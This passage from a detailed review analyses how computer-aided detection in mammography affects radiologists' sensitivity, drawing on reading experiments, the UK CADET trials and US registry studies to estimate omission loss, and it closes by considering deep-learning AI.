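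Even with these easily recognised tumours, cues seem to affect judgement as well as search. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that participants were more likely to misidentify a mass when it fell outside the CAD prompt. Less searching cannot explain this mistake, because the participants had already found the mass.

### Showing CAD only on request

Some researchers concluded that if readers use CAD to help them decide, the software should be designed for that. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) built a workstation that showed no prompts by default. When a reader clicked on a suspicious spot, the workstation showed whether CAD had marked it and how suspicious the software rated it. Marks elsewhere stayed hidden, so they could neither distract the reader nor point out a tumour she had overlooked.

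Nine readers, four of them screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms, judged 120 Dutch screening cases both with and without this system. Forty of the cases had cancers, all of them masses that the original readers had missed. Readers got credit for a cancer only if they located it. Mean sensitivity, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, rose from 25.1% without the system to 34.8% with it (p = 0.012), and reading took hardly any longer.

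| Mean sensitivity | Without CAD | With CAD on request | Reader and CAD scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. The four radiologists' average rose by 4.4 points, and one of them did worse with CAD. The overall gain is therefore a poor estimate of how much the system would help a typical screening radiologist.

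The formula in the last column is close to the Bayes example. For each spot a reader had reported without CAD, Samulski and colleagues averaged the reader's score with the software's, entering zero for the software if it had marked nothing there. A missing mark therefore counted against the finding, and average sensitivity still rose by nearly 8 points. The formula did better than the radiologists' own weighing of the CAD information. Samulski and colleagues suggest that readers need practice in deciding how much weight to give it.

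On average, readers clicked on all but five of the 41 cancer regions that CAD had detected, so they had at least considered most of these tumours. This supports the view that many misses are errors of judgement, although the readers knew that a third of the cases were cancers and probably searched harder than they would at work.

A later experiment compared CAD on request with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, including 80 cancers, using both methods, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. Their average score for locating cancers at low false-positive rates rose significantly, from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with CAD on request, but did not change with prompts.

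Neither result settles whether CAD on request avoids omission loss. A reader who clicks on a tumour and gets no mark is falsely reassured, as before, and perhaps more strongly because she asked about that exact spot. In the 2010 experiment, CAD missed seven of the 40 cancers, but Samulski and colleagues give no separate results for those seven. The published results of the later experiment are also averages over all 80 cancers. Readers may also request CAD too rarely. When Kunar let volunteers decide after a first answer whether to see the cues, they chose to see them on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the cues appeared automatically.

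## What UK screening studies showed

In the main experiments that measured omission loss, at least a third of the mammograms came from women with cancer, and no woman's care depended on the reading. Two UK studies led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, CADET I and CADET II (Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial), came closer to everyday screening. Both tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers without it. Measuring omission loss requires comparing one reader with CAD to one reader without it, which neither study was designed to do.

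### Old mammograms, read again with CAD

CADET I used 10,267 mammograms that two screening centres had double read in 1996. Eight radiologists read them again years later, with each mammogram going to one who had not read it in 1996 (Ridley, 2006, *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms*). The radiologist noted any abnormalities and made a recommendation, then looked at ImageChecker's prompts and made a final recommendation.

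With CAD, the single readers recalled 49.1% of the 230 women whose cancers were diagnosed by the end of the next screening round in 1999, compared with 42.6% for the original pairs. But the single readers also recalled more women overall, 8.6% compared with 6.5%, and readers who are more willing to recall women will find more cancers with or without software. The single readers also knew that the set contained extra cancers and that nobody would act on their decisions.

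*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* sorts readers' final decisions by what CAD had marked. Longer follow-up of the women brought the number of cancers to 315, which the study compares with a random sample of normal cases. Subtracting one row of its results from another separates the unprompted cancers into cases CAD marked incorrectly and cases it did not mark.

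| CADET I, final decision with CAD | Cases | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 119 | 97 | 82% |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 85 | 21 | 25% |
| Unmarked cancers | 108 | 8 | 7% |
| Normal cases with prompts | 555 | 40 | 7% |
| Normal cases without prompts | 306 | 5 | 2% |

Readers recalled 82% of the cancers that CAD prompted and 15% (29 of 193) of those it did not. Most of that difference probably did not come from how readers used the prompts. At least 155 of the 193 unprompted cancers were found at the 1999 screen or later, and many of them may have been too small to see in 1996, or not yet present. Every cancer that was invisible in 1996 was counted as unprompted, because a prompt was scored as correct only if the 1996 film showed at least minimal signs of cancer at that spot.

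The 15% also comes from readers using CAD, and no single reader read the mammograms of the 193 cancers in a separate session without it, so there is no unaided figure for comparison. Even with both figures, including the invisible cancers would make any loss in detection look much smaller. If readers without CAD would have recalled 19 more of these women, the loss would be 10 percentage points among all 193 cancers, but 32 points among the visible ones if only 60 were visible.

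### Were the readers misled?

Gilbert and colleagues viewed the same 29 recalls more favourably. They wrote that the recalls showed readers were "not misled" by the absence of a correct prompt and were using CAD as the manufacturers intended.

The recalls show that readers sometimes acted without a prompt, but they may still have missed many cancers that they would have recalled without CAD. In the City University experiment, readers using CAD recalled 21% of the cancers it left unmarked, compared with 46% for unaided readers.

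Some of the 29 recalls may not have been responses to cancer. If readers had recalled these women at the same rates as healthy women with and without prompts, they would have recalled about eight. Other possible reasons for the recalls, according to the paper, include ordinary variation between readers, extra vigilance during a study and better reading skills than in 1996.

The double reading from 1996 offers a rough check. According to Ridley, the original pairs recalled only ten of the 230 women with cancer whom the single reader with CAD did not, while the single reader recalled 25 whom the pairs had not. Missing prompts can therefore explain at most ten cancers that the pairs caught and the single reader missed, and fewer if CAD correctly prompted some of the ten. But the new readers recalled about a third more women than the pairs had. Readers equally willing to recall women, but working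 without CAD, might have found more of the unprompted cancers than the readers with CAD did. CADET I had no such readers.

The best cancers for testing the claim would be those that were clearly visible in 1996 but that CAD failed to prompt, and there were very few. According to the paper's table, CAD correctly prompted 80 of the 85 cancers detected at the 1996 screen and missed five. Yet the discussion lists eight of the 29 recalled women as having "screen detected" cancers and 21 as having subsequent ones. If "screen detected" means detected in 1996, eight is impossible, because CAD missed only five of those cancers. Eight and 21 are exactly the numbers of recalled women with unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers, so the discussion probably mislabels these counts.

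A correct count for the five cancers would not settle the question either, because the 1996 readers had found all five by definition. A new reader, with or without CAD, could only match them or do worse.

### One reader with CAD against two without

CADET II took place during routine screening. Its main paper, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), reports that the team randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Brentnall, Duffy and colleagues explain in *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2011) that the trial included the two small groups because readers might have read differently if they had been certain that someone else would read every mammogram.

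The comparison covers the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both by two readers and by a single reader with CAD. Together the two methods found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 (87.7%) and the single reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). Brentnall and colleagues report that both methods found 170 of the cancers, only double reading found 29, and only the single reader with CAD found 28. The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women (3.9%) than double reading did (3.4%).

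These sensitivities are too high because the researchers did not yet have complete data on interval cancers, as they acknowledged in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). As in the US studies of sequential reading, the count leaves out cancers that CAD and all the readers missed.

The near tie is also imprecise. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity that extends about 7 points in either direction. They rated CADET II the only study of adequate quality, but still judged the evidence insufficient to say that one reader with CAD was as accurate as two. They also noted that all the study's readers had at least six years of experience, which limits how far the result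 applies.

Even a perfectly precise tie would leave the omission loss unknown, because one method adds CAD and the other adds a second reader. Suppose that any reader alone finds half of the unprompted cancers, that two readers' misses are independent, and that a recall by either is enough. Two readers would then find 75% of those cancers and a single reader with CAD would find 50%, a gap of 25 points with no omission loss. The single reader could make up the difference on prompted cancers, so the methods could tie overall with an omission loss of any size, including zero. A deficit on unprompted cancers also does not prove that there was an omission loss.

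The trial's records may contain the data for the missing comparison. Brentnall and colleagues tabulate cancers and recalls for the first reader of each pair. If those are that reader's own decisions, and not the pair's, they show how one person without CAD judged the same mammograms, and researchers could compare first readers with CAD readers on only the cancers that CAD did not mark. The comparison would be imperfect, because a first reader who knows a colleague will check the film may take less care than one working alone.

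### Lesion types as an indirect test

If the absence of a CAD prompt leads readers to miss cancers, a reader with CAD should do worst on the kinds of tumour that CAD detects poorly. Jonathan James and colleagues published the relevant counts in 2010, and Yee (2010) reproduces them in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*. Parenchymal deformity is another name for architectural distortion. An asymmetric density is a dense area in one breast with no counterpart in the other.

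| Type of cancer in CADET II | Cancers found by either method | Found by single reader with CAD | Found by double reading | Correctly prompted by CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 145 | 132 (91%) | 129 (89%) | 87% |
| Microcalcification | 54 | 48 (89%) | 47 (87%) | 100% |
| Parenchymal deformity | 14 | 7 (50%) | 13 (93%) | 50% |
| Asymmetric density | 6 | 5 (83%) | 3 (50%) | 80% |

Eight further cancers had no recorded type. The deformities fit the prediction well. CAD looked for a dense centre, which deformities lack, so it prompted only half of them. The single reader also found only half, and James and colleagues linked this poor result to CAD's.

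The other rows fit less well. CAD prompted every microcalcification for which there were data, but the single reader found only one more than the pair did. The single reader also found two more of the six asymmetric densities, but that difference could easily be chance.

Double reading would still find more deformities than single reading if CAD had no effect on readers. These tumours are hard to recognise, and Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* quotes James as saying that they are common among missed and interval cancers. A second reader helps most with such findings. If two equally good readers whose misses are independent find 13 of 14 deformities between them, each would find about ten alone. That accounts for roughly half of the gap between 13 and seven.

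The remaining three cancers are too few to support a conclusion. Overall, the two methods' ability to find cancers varied significantly by lesion type. But for deformities alone, double reading found seven that the single reader missed, and the single reader found one that double reading missed. If each method were equally likely to find a cancer the other missed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

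### Correct prompts that readers dismissed

The lesion-type test assumes that CAD had failed to prompt the deformities the single reader missed. Gilbert's team later checked this kind of assumption by looking up the prompts for individual cancers. According to AuntMinnie's conference report, 201 cancers had prompt data, and the single reader "recalled 160 of the cases and ignored 16 correctly marked cases".

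The figures of 160 recalls and 201 cancers make sense if the 160 are recalls of correctly prompted cancers only. If they were all the recalls, 41 cancers would have been missed, but in the trial paper the single reader missed only 29 of all 227. Counting only correctly prompted cancers would give 176 correct prompts in all, which agrees with the other published counts. The same report lists correct prompts for 117 masses, 48 microcalcifications and seven deformities. James's 80% for asymmetric densities would add four if five of the six had prompt data, also making 176.

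In that reading, the single reader dismissed 16 of 176 correct prompts, or 9%. Breast density, tumour size and the number and size of the prompts made no apparent difference, but the subtlety of the cancer did. Readers dismissed the prompts on 12 of 31 subtle cancers and on only four of the more obvious ones.

Readers dismissed correct prompts more often in CADET I than in CADET II, passing over 22 of 119 correctly prompted cancers (18%). Many of those cancers had shown only slight signs in 1996, whereas every cancer in CADET II was clear enough for at least one method to find. The CADET I software drew larger prompts where it calculated a higher chance of cancer. Readers dismissed three of 52 large mass prompts on cancers (6%) but seven of 24 small ones (29%). Gilbert and colleagues caution that they could not separate the effect of a prompt's size from that of the tumour's appearance.

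The same reconstruction gives 25 unprompted cancers in CADET II. The single reader with CAD missed 29 cancers, of which CAD had correctly prompted 16, so at most 13 of the missed cancers were unprompted. At least three were unprompted, because the reader missed seven deformities and CAD had correctly prompted only four of them. The reader therefore recalled between 12 and 22 of the 25 unprompted cancers, or 48% to 88%. This range is wide, covers only reading with CAD, and excludes every cancer that both methods missed, so it cannot be used to calculate an omission loss.

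An earlier conference report, AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, gives somewhat different numbers. In that report, CAD marked 80% of the cancers, compared with the 88% implied by 176 out of 201, and the single reader ignored 12% of correct prompts. CAD correctly prompted 68% of the cancers that only double reading found, which would be about 20 of the 29. The range for unprompted cancers is therefore provisional, but in both versions CAD correctly prompted more than half of the cancers that only double reading found.

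The results for deformities show how the lesion-type comparison can mislead. CAD correctly prompted seven of the 14 deformities, and the single reader recalled three of those women and dismissed the prompts for the other four. Of the seven women without a correct prompt, the reader recalled four. The lack of a prompt may have contributed to the three misses in that group, but the reader did no better on the deformities that CAD had marked.

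## What US registries can and cannot show

The UK screening studies had no comparison group of single readers working without CAD. Such readers were common in the US, where radiologists usually read alone and, for about a decade, some clinics used CAD while others did not. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammography registries, links the records of ordinary clinics to cancer registries. Its researchers can therefore count the women who were not recalled but were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Studies of sequential reading omit most of these women.

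Three analyses of the consortium's data showed no clear gain in cancer detection with CAD. None measured omission loss, because the researchers knew which mammograms radiologists had read with CAD but not which cancers the software had marked.

### Three analyses of one network

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first analysis in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado. Seven of the facilities installed ImageChecker during those years. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% before installation to 87.2% after, and biopsies rose by 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the period with CAD included only 156 cancers, and the rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.32).

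The team also fitted a model to the results from all the facilities, adjusting for differences among the women, radiologists and clinics. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without (P = 0.005), so the team concluded that radiologists read less accurately with CAD.

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) repeated the work with far more data in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They had over 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women in seven states, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*, and 25 of the 90 facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2006. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no difference. If sensitivity without CAD was about 80%, as in the first analysis, that interval runs from a 3-point fall to a 4-point rise. Specificity was again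 lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.87).

In the third analysis, published in 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Lehman had also worked on the 2006 experiment with 19 radiologists that found a 7.3-point omission loss.

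For 2007 and 2011, the table shows the change at clinics that installed CAD. For 2015, it shows the difference between mammograms read without and with it. The 1.4-point rise in sensitivity comes from *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer from Clinical Mammographic* (Levman, 2013), and the 2011 detection rates come from *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011).

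| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity | All cancers found per 1,000 | Invasive cancers found | DCIS found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | +3.6 points | −3.0 points | 4.15 to 4.20 | 2.98 to 2.63 | 1.17 to 1.57 |
| 2011 | +1.4 points | about −1 point | 3.6 to 3.2 | 2.8 to 2.3 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 2015 | −2.0 points | +0.2 points | 4.1 and 4.1 | 3.0 and 2.9 | 0.9 and 1.2 |

DCIS, or ductal carcinoma in situ, is cancer that has not spread beyond the milk duct where it began. It often shows up as calcifications, which CAD detected very well. Radiologists found more DCIS with CAD in all three analyses, though the increase was significant only in the 2015 analysis. Fenton's team saw the same pattern in a separate study of Medicare patients. The ASCO Post reports that women screened with CAD had 17% more DCIS diagnoses and 6% more early invasive cancer diagnoses. Some DCIS would never become dangerous,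 and doctors disagree about how much finding more of it helps women.

The counts from the 2007 analysis suggest that radiologists found fewer invasive cancers with CAD mainly because there were fewer to find, rather than because of omission loss, even though CAD was worse at prompting masses. The number of women diagnosed with an invasive cancer within a year of screening, whether or not the radiologist had recalled them, fell from 3.8 per 1,000 before the seven facilities installed CAD to 3.3 per 1,000 afterwards. Radiologists found about 78% of these cancers before CAD and 80% after.

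### Objections and replies

Many radiologists rejected the 2007 analysis. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2007), they objected that the software was out of date and that its users, who had worked with it for two to 25 months, were still learning. New users tend to recall more women, which could explain the fall in specificity. Fenton's team had tested this explanation by excluding the first three months at each facility, and specificity looked slightly worse. Three months may be too short. Lehman's team later excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results did not change.

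Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, criticised the pooling of seven facilities that adopted CAD with 36 that never did, and he thought the resulting accuracy curve looked wrong. His worry about pooling is reasonable, because a model can adjust only for differences that researchers measured. However, the article containing his criticism also says that the radiologists with CAD were more experienced and more likely to double read, and the study's tables show the opposite. The pooling also does not affect the fall in specificity at the seven facilities, which Fenton's team measured by comparing each period with the one before it.

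The most relevant objection came from Daniel Kopans of Harvard Medical School, who said the study was not designed to show whether CAD reduced the number of overlooked cancers. For the same reason, it could not show whether CAD led radiologists to overlook other cancers. Fenton suggested that radiologists might find some cancers because of CAD but "miss others that are not marked".

Several critics also blamed misuse, since some radiologists reportedly looked at the prompts before reading the mammogram. Fenton replied that how radiologists actually use CAD is what affects women. Including such readings is a strength of the registries for measuring omission loss, because skipping the first reading is one way the loss could arise.

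The 2011 analysis drew similar complaints. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Michael Linver objected that the data were old, and Bonnie Rush objected that the researchers had not said which CAD products the clinics used. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh took the results as a warning. She wondered whether radiologists had become complacent and stopped following up subtle masses and asymmetries, although they knew that CAD marked these less reliably than calcifications. That would be an omission loss, but the analysis could not show whether it had happened.

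### A practice that did well with CAD

Matthew Gromet's study of Charlotte Radiology, a large practice in North Carolina, gave CAD's supporters their best evidence from routine screening. The practice double read its mammograms until 2003, then switched to single reading with ImageChecker. The same nine radiologists read throughout, and they had far more practice with CAD than the radiologists in Fenton's 2007 analysis. Yee (2008) reports in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that they averaged 13,201 mammograms each, compared with 821 in Fenton's analysis.

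| Charlotte Radiology, 2001 to 2005 | Mammograms | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 112,413 | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Both readers | the same 112,413 | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 118,808 | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

One reader with CAD seems to have had slightly higher sensitivity than two readers without it. Gromet (2008) states in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms* that the difference was not statistically significant, but Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) describes all the findings as significant.

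The comparison with the first reader is closer to the one needed to measure omission loss. Sensitivity was 9 percentage points higher with CAD, but the detection rate rose by only 2%. These results differ partly because of how the practice learned about missed cancers.

In the double-reading years, second readers found about 38 cancers that first readers had missed, and all of them counted as misses by the first readers. After 2003 there was no second reader, so if a radiologist using CAD missed a similar cancer, it counted as a miss only when a doctor diagnosed it during the follow-up period.

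The published rates imply that first readers found about 463 cancers and that both readers missed another 68. If none of the 38 cancers found only by the second reader would otherwise have come to light in time to be counted, the first readers' sensitivity would have been 463 out of 531, or 87%. CAD's advantage would then shrink from 9 percentage points to 3, a difference that could be due to chance. If some of the 38 would have come to light, the advantage would be between 3 and 9 points. The prospect of a second reading may also have made first readers less careful.

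Gromet's results are evidence against a large net harm from CAD among very experienced readers. They do not include a separate figure for cancers CAD did not mark, so readers could have missed more of those and made up for it by finding more of the cancers it did mark.

### Missed cancers that count as healthy women

The same problem affects the consortium's figures. If a radiologist misses a cancer and nobody diagnoses it until the next screen, more than a year later, the registry analysis counts the first mammogram as a correct negative. Levman argued that this hid much of CAD's benefit in both of Fenton's analyses.

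He gives the example of a screening centre that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women have a cancer diagnosed after a negative mammogram, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then helps the centre find 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited until the next screen, and measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. If those 100 cancers had counted as misses before CAD, the earlier sensitivity would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the measured improvement would have been about 9 points instead of less than 2.

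Levman is right that this way of counting makes differences look smaller, but his conclusion that CAD was helping does not follow. He notes that in the 2011 analysis, clinics with CAD had lower sensitivity than clinics that never adopted it. Miscounting alone cannot explain that result, because in his example it shrinks the measured gain but does not reverse it.

The same arithmetic can hide harm. Suppose CAD makes the readers in Levman's example miss 100 of the 800 cancers they would have found, and all 100 are found at the next screen. In the first year, measured sensitivity is 700 out of 900, or 77.8%. That is a fall of about 2 points, although the readers now find 700 of 1,000 cancers instead of 800. In the second year they miss another 100 but find the 100 left over from the first. With 800 cancers found and 200 counted as missed, measured sensitivity returns to 80%, even though 100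 women are still diagnosed a year late every year.

Nishikawa pointed out in 2011 that if CAD helps radiologists find cancers a year earlier, the detection rate will rise only in the first year, because those cancers will be missing from the next year's total. An unchanged detection rate over several years is therefore poor evidence that CAD has no effect.

Levman recommends looking at the detection rate in the first round of screening with CAD, and at the size and stage of the tumours. Much of the 2007 data with CAD came from a first round, since the facilities had used it for 18 months on average. The detection rate rose by only 1%, but the confidence interval included the 12.5% rise in Levman's example.

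Fenton and colleagues examined tumour size and stage in 2011. The average invasive tumour measured 18.6 millimetres before CAD and 19.4 after, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.25). The share of invasive cancers at stage 1 was 60% before and 58% after. These figures show no sign that CAD led to earlier diagnosis, but they would not reveal a modest omission loss either. If CAD delayed the diagnosis of 3% of cancers and each grew by 5 millimetres in the meantime, the average size would rise by only 0.15 millimetres.

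### How a gain can cancel a loss

Even a registry that counted every missed cancer could report no change while readers did worse on unprompted cancers. If q is the share of cancers that CAD prompts correctly, readers gain G points (the prompting gain) on that share and lose L points (the omission loss) on the rest. This gives the formula from the discussion of study design, with q in place of s:

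change in sensitivity = q × G − (1 − q) × L

The net change does not depend on how good the readers were without CAD.

If CAD prompts 85% of cancers, a 1.3-point gain in detection of those cancers offsets a 7.3-point loss among the rest. A gain of 3.2 points offsets a loss of 18, and a gain of 4.4 offsets a loss of 25. Gains of that size are plausible. A null result from a registry could therefore mean that CAD had no effect, or that a small gain on a large group of cancers offset a substantial loss on a small group.

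The next table shows the effect of the losses if no gain offset them. The 7.3-point loss comes from the experiment by Taplin, Rutter and Lehman. The other two are the City University team's losses, 18 points for all unprompted cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, uncorrected for differences between the groups of readers. Applying the 25 points to every unprompted cancer is deliberately pessimistic. The extra misses are calculated using 5.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the rate among women screened with CAD in the 2015 analysis.

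| Omission loss | CAD prompts 75% of cancers | CAD prompts 85% | CAD prompts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 points | −1.8 points, one extra miss per 10,700 screens | −1.1 points, one per 18,000 | −0.4 points, one per 54,000 |
| 18 points | −4.5 points, one per 4,400 | −2.7 points, one per 7,300 | −0.9 points, one per 22,000 |
| 25 points | −6.3 points, one per 3,100 | −3.8 points, one per 5,200 | −1.3 points, one per 16,000 |

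In the middle column, for example, CAD leaves 15% of cancers unprompted. If readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 18 points, their overall sensitivity falls by 0.15 × 18 = 2.7 points. At 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screens, that means 0.14 more missed cancers per 1,000 screens, or one in about 7,300 screens. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would miss one more cancer every three or four years.

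If the consortium's clinics were typical, US radiologists were reading roughly 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD by 2012. At that volume, in the middle column, the three losses would mean about 1,400, 3,600 or 4,900 extra misses a year among unprompted cancers. Any gain from prompting would make the net change smaller, but it would help other women and would not bring the missed diagnoses forward.

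The right value of q is uncertain. A review cited by Azavedo and colleagues put CAD's sensitivity at 98% to 99% for cancers that appear as microcalcifications and 75% to 89% for others, in some cases as low as 50%. About 15% to 20% of cancers found by screening appear as microcalcifications. Without the 50% figure, these numbers imply CAD prompted between 78% and 91% of the cancers that screening found.

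Registry sensitivity also counts cancers that screening missed, and CAD marked a smaller share of those. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it marked only 16 of the 31 interval cancers. In the 2015 analysis, radiologists using CAD missed 15% of the cancers. If CAD prompted 85% of the cancers they found and about half of those they missed, q would be about 80%, between the first two columns. However, some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Readers could not have seen those cancers with or without CAD, so these cancers add to the unprompted total but not to the loss.

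A registry study would need nearly 3 million mammograms with CAD and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.1-point fall from 87.3% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2.7-point fall would take about 510,000 in each group, and a 3.8-point fall about 270,000. Lehman's team had fewer than 130,000 without CAD.

### Lehman's two-point gap

In the 2015 analysis, sensitivity was 2 points lower with CAD. After adjustment for age, race, time since the last mammogram, year and registry, the odds ratio was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). From a sensitivity of 87.3%, that interval corresponds to anything between a fall of nearly 7 points and a rise of 1 point. This range includes no change, as well as the falls of 1.1, 2.7 and 3.8 points in the table.

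The gap also depends on how the team analysed the data. For its accuracy curves, the team fitted a different model to the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer. That model gave sensitivities of 84.9% with CAD and 89.3% without, a gap of 4.4 points. The 2-point gap should come from the same radiologists, because the main analysis of sensitivity excluded anyone who had read no cancers. If there was no prompting gain and CAD prompted 85% of cancers, the 2-point gap would require an omission loss of 13 points, and the 4.4-point gap a loss of 29.

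Some of the gap in sensitivity comes from how recently the women had been screened, rather than from CAD. Of the mammograms read with CAD, 73% were from women who had been screened a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Cancers are harder to find in these women because the previous screen has already caught the more obvious ones. The raw gap is 2.2 percentage points, but it would have been about 1.5 if the women screened without CAD had had the same mix of screening intervals as those screened with it.

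The women differed in other ways too. About a third of the mammograms read without CAD were from Asian women or Pacific Islanders, compared with 7% of those read with it. Breast density was missing for 40% of the mammograms without CAD and 14% of those with it. This gap matters because dense tissue hides cancers, and the main model did not adjust for density.

Radiologists found about 25% more DCIS with CAD, which suggests that CAD affected what they detected. Measured sensitivity for DCIS barely reflects this difference and was over 93% both with and without CAD. DCIS seldom causes symptoms, so a case that a radiologist misses will usually go undetected until a later screen and never be counted as a miss.

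They also found 0.14 fewer invasive cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or one fewer per 7,000. An 18-point omission loss would produce almost exactly this difference if 85% of cancers were prompted. But the difference was well within the range of chance (P = 0.30), so it is weak evidence that a gain on calcifications and a loss on masses cancel out.

### The 107 radiologists who read both ways

Of the 271 radiologists in the 2015 analysis, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without, so the team could compare each radiologist's results under both conditions. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This is the strongest evidence from the registry analyses that CAD made readers miss cancers.

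Omission loss could explain the whole difference in sensitivity only if it were very large. The subgroup's own sensitivities differ by 6.3 points. If CAD prompted 85% of the cancers and produced no gain, sensitivity for the other 15% would have to fall by 42 points. The required fall would be 25 points if CAD prompted 75% of the cancers, and over 100, which is impossible, if it prompted 95%. Applying the odds ratio to the 87.3% sensitivity in the main analysis is a less suitable method, and gives a difference of about 9 points and a required fall of 59 with 85% prompted. Any gain from prompting would make the required fall larger.

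A 42-point loss in recall of the cancers CAD did not mark is hard to believe. In the experiment by Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, unaided radiologists recalled only 37% of these cancers, so they could not have lost 42 points even by missing every one. Radiologists in screening practice may do better. If they recalled 95% of the marked cancers when reading without CAD, they would have to recall about 59% of the unmarked ones to reach 89.6% overall. A 42-point loss would then mean that with CAD they missed seven in ten of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have recalled. Taplin's radiologists missed about one in five of such cancers, and even the City University team's uncorrected figures imply only about one in three.

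A general reluctance to recall does not explain much either. Specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it. In the threshold model used earlier for the reading experiments, a rise in specificity of that size would lower sensitivity by about 1 point.

Differences between the mammograms are a likelier explanation for much of the gap. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual. Those mammograms may have come from a second clinic with different patients or equipment, or from the months before a clinic installed CAD. Lehman's team adjusted the subgroup analysis for age, race and time since the last mammogram, but not for the year, the registry or breast density. They acknowledged that radiologists might have used CAD more for difficult mammograms, and advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

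The number of cancers was also small. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 226 cancers at the average rate for mammograms read that way. They missed about 24 of these, and would have missed about 38 if their sensitivity had been the same as with CAD. The finding therefore depends on a difference of roughly 14 cancers.

The other radiologists in the analysis, who either always or never used CAD, give further reason for doubt. If cancer was equally common among both groups' patients, the published totals imply a sensitivity of about 89% for those who always used CAD and about 86% for those who never did. Sensitivity was therefore higher with CAD when comparing different radiologists, but lower when comparing mammograms that the same radiologists read with and without it. These rough figures suggest that differences between clinics, patients and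 radiologists were at least as large as any effect of CAD.

The subgroup result does not rule out a smaller loss. The upper end of the confidence interval is an odds ratio of 0.97, which would lower sensitivity by only 0.3 points. An omission loss of 2 points, about the average in the UK trial with 50 readers, would be enough to cause that drop.

A registry could separate the benefit of CAD's prompts from the harm of its omissions if it stored CAD's output with each mammogram and researchers also ran the software on the mammograms read without it. Even then, assuming that CAD prompted 85% of cancers, the 2015 data would have included only about 96 cancers read without CAD that the software would have failed to prompt. If unaided radiologists recalled about half of these, the analysis would have had a good chance of detecting that using CAD lowered recall of unprompted cancers by 16 percentage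 points or more, but would probably have missed a drop of 7 points.

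## Applying the old results to deep-learning AI

The registries could not isolate omission loss, so any estimate for current software has to start from the reading experiments with first-generation CAD. Whether the losses in those experiments apply to a deep-learning product (called AI from here on) depends on how many cancers the software misses, how many false prompts it places, and whether it also scores the whole examination. It also depends on when readers see the output, how much they trust it, and whether one or two people read each mammogram.

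### The share of cancers that AI misses

A lower miss rate helps directly, because the net-change formula counts omission loss only in proportion to the share of cancers that the software misses. If CAD misses 15% of cancers and readers lose 7.3 points on them, as in the experiment by Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, overall sensitivity falls by 1.1 points before any prompting gain. If AI misses only 5%, the same loss costs 0.4 points. But if the loss per missed cancer is three times as large, the advantage disappears:

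0.05 × 22 points = 0.15 × 7.3 points = 1.1 points

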